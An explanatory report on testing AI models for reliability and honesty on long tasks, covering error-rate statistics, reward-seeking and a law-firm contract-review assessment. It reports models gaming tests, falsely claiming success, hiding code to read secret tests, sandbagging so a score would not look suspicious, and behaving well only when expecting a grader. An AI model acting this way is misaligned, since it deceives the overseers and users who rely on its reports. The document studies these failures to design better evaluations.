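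Results on easy-to-hard training are mixed, but there is some direct evidence that good behaviour can spread beyond the training tasks. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education. They rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction. In a summary of the work, OpenAI reports improvements on dozens of benchmarks and writes that the gains "generalize beyond the domains used for training and persist under adversarial pressure".

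*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and its own training data. It found the same main results on GPT-OSS-20B, including improvements in areas left out of training, but much weaker results on other models. The paper suggests that its data may not have been good enough to improve those models, or that the newer ones had less room to improve.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning teaches only narrow habits. However, the training rewarded good traits directly, so the results don't show that training on mathematics or code would have the same effect. The benchmarks also consist of situations that someone knows how to score. A model that behaves well whenever it expects to be graded could do well on all of them.

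### Is the method right, and do errors stay rare?

Random tests can't establish that a model uses the intended procedure. The targeted tests from earlier sections (inputs that defeat a likely shortcut, altered procedures, and changes to a model's internal signals) can each rule out particular shortcuts, but there may be others that nobody has thought of.

Long tasks also require a much lower error rate than a short test can establish. If a model is tested on 300 single steps and gets all 300 right, its step accuracy is probably above 99%. But if errors are independent, completing 99% of 1,000-step tasks requires an error rate of about one in 100,000, and showing this would take about 300,000 steps without an error.

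An overseer could get those 300,000 steps by testing the model on 300 whole tasks of 1,000 steps each. This is a better test than 300,000 isolated steps because it doesn't assume that errors are independent or equally likely throughout a task. For example, it will reveal whether step accuracy falls as the text grows.

### Failing at a task and reporting success

Competence and honesty about failure are separate. A weak model that reliably reports its failures can be useful, because someone else can then do the work. On tasks that nobody checks, it may be more useful than a stronger model that hides its failures.

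Impossible tasks are a convenient way to test honesty, because the right response is to report that the task can't be done. Bowkis and colleagues cite two results on impossible coding tasks, each reported by the model's developer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures measure different behaviours, so they don't show which model is more honest.

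The effect of false reports depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose it completes a share $c$ of its tasks and reports all of these as successes, and it also reports success on a share $h$ of its failures. The share of its success reports that are true is then

$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)h}.$$

| Tasks completed | Success reports that are true, if $h$ = 1% | Success reports that are true, if $h$ = 29% |
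|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | 78% |
| 10% | 92% | 28% |

On easy tasks, even the model that often lies about its failures gives mostly true reports, because it has few failures to lie about. On tasks it usually fails, most of its success reports are false. So an overseer can't learn how far to trust reports on hard tasks by checking reports on easy ones, even if the model's honesty doesn't change. GPT-5.5's 29% may be too high for difficult but possible tasks, since Bowkis and colleagues note that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder.

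Newer models have also cheated. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

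Another of their examples, from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, shows that cheating doesn't always produce a suspiciously good result. A model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Doing the task or pleasing the grader

Many models learn from a grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. A model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it believes the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking.

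Reward-seeking is different from cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could pass a program's tests by writing the expected outputs directly into the code. The model decides against this because a grader would probably notice. It does the task as intended only because it expects to be checked, and it might cheat if it believed nobody would check.

Training on checked answers has difficulty telling the two tendencies apart. Suppose that in half of its attempts, a model reasons about what the grader wants, and that each update makes every kind of attempt more common in proportion to its average reward. Then

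$$\text{change in the share} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{reasoning about the grader},\ \text{reward})}{\text{average reward}}.$$

If both kinds of attempt succeed equally often, the covariance is zero and the share of attempts that reason about the grader stays at one half, however long training continues. If those attempts succeed 60% of the time and ordinary attempts succeed 50% of the time, the share rises to 55% after one update and, if the success rates don't change, to 97% after 20. A small advantage, such as noticing what the tests cover, could be enough to make reasoning about the grader dominant.

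The formula is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to a model trained on school mathematics with reinforcement learning. An internal feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it later became stronger or weaker, though the size and course of the change varied. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops a related method, Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which training pressures make a trait more common, so developers can look for the cause of a bad trait before trying to remove it.

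Flaws in the grader can give reward-seeking an advantage. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes four training games with built-in loopholes. In one kind, the model could tamper with its reward, and in another, it evaluated its own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### What changed when beliefs about the grader changed

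Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking by creating a conflict between what the grader rewards and what someone else prefers. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing both. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to either keep an explicit promise or break it to finish the work.

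If only the grader's preference had been changed, the result would have been ambiguous. A model disposed to help its users might treat the grader's preference as evidence of what users want, and change its behaviour to help them. Giving the users and the grader opposite preferences rules out this explanation.

The team ran the test on two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

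| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. It kept its promise 91% of the time with one set of documents and 13% of the time with the other. An overseer who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model valued honesty.

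To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. Across 14 coding evaluations, the o3 checkpoints also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use, although the trend varied between evaluations.

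The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) attempted a replication by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The o3 checkpoints also differ from the finished model that OpenAI released. So the experiments show that a model can become more reward-seeking during training, but not how common this is among models in use.

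In a simple mathematical model, *Physics of RL* finds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Working out what the grader rewards can help on every kind of task, whereas a habit suited to one kind of task helps only with that kind. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, the broad training that makes models more competent on unfamiliar tasks could also make their good behaviour depend more on being graded.

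Reading a model's reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem either. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of representing a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

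On a hard task, a reward-seeking model might put its effort into making its work look good to a reviewer. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares this to building a Potemkin village, a set of impressive fronts with nothing behind them. Easy tasks wouldn't reveal this behavior if doing the work properly was the simplest way to satisfy the reviewer on them.

### A practical assessment

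The law firm can test most of the premises directly if it has some long contracts with known answers. Its lawyers could insert conflicting definitions into contracts they have already reviewed in full and record where each one is. Inserted conflicts may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the tests should also include old contracts whose conflicts were discovered in a dispute. The firm should use private documents, because the model may have seen public ones in training.

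The firm could test 300 contracts at each of 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 pages and plot accuracy against length. It shouldn't extend the curve beyond the longest contracts tested, since accuracy can stay almost perfect over a long range and then fall quickly. If the model makes no errors, the upper limit on its error rate at each length is 1% at 95% confidence, but the chance that at least one of the five limits is wrong could be 23%. Testing 459 contracts at each length, again with no errors, would reduce that chance to 5% for the same 1% limits.

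A random sample of contracts may not include the ones the model gets wrong. If one contract in 1,000 has some feature that always causes an error, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. The lawyers should therefore also write contracts designed to cause errors. They could put conflicting definitions on pages 3 and 390, use two terms that differ by one word, or define a term through a chain of five other terms. The firm should report these results separately, because they don't give the error rate on ordinary contracts.

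The model should list every definition it found, with its page number, and give a verdict on each pair that might conflict. A program can check that the quoted text is on that page, and lawyers can check a sample of the verdicts. This would catch some correct reports that came from wrong comparisons. It would also show whether the model missed a definition or misjudged one it had found, two errors that need different remedies.

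To test honesty, some test contracts should refer to a missing appendix, so that nobody could complete the check. The firm should record how often the model reports the problem and how often it reports the check as complete. A model that invents the contents of the appendix would fail this test even if it made no errors on complete contracts.

The firm could give the model the same contracts with two instructions, one saying that a lawyer will check the whole report and the other saying that a lawyer will check only the first 50 pages. If the model misses more conflicts after page 50 with the second instruction, its effort depends on whether it expects a check. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that its effort doesn't depend on this, because the model may recognize the test. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a test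 and chose what the user wanted.

If the firm is training its own model, it should repeat the training with several random seeds and run every test on each version, because the seed can affect behaviour as well as accuracy. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model 60 times from the same weights, with the same prompts in the same order. The models behaved very differently, and some made claims about having feelings that the original model never made. They chose their own rewards, which probably allowed more variation than checked answers would. Still, a good result from one training run doesn't guarantee a good result from the next, so the firm should repeat the assessment whenever its supplier updates the model.

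Once the model is in use, lawyers should fully check a random sample of its real reports without announcing which ones. If they find no errors in 60 reports, the upper limit on the error rate is about 5%. This limit is less precise than the original test's, but it applies to the contracts the firm actually handles. Random checks may also help with a reward-seeking model, since it can't predict which reports nobody will read.

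The firm then has to write down when lawyers may rely on the model. Suppose the model made no errors up to 200 pages, missed several conflicts at 400 pages, and handled the difficult cases well except for long chains of definitions. A suitable rule would let lawyers rely on it to find conflicting definitions in the kinds of contract tested, up to 200 pages, with an estimated error rate below 1%. Lawyers would still have to check longer contracts, any contract with a long chain of definitions, and every other kind of legal problem.
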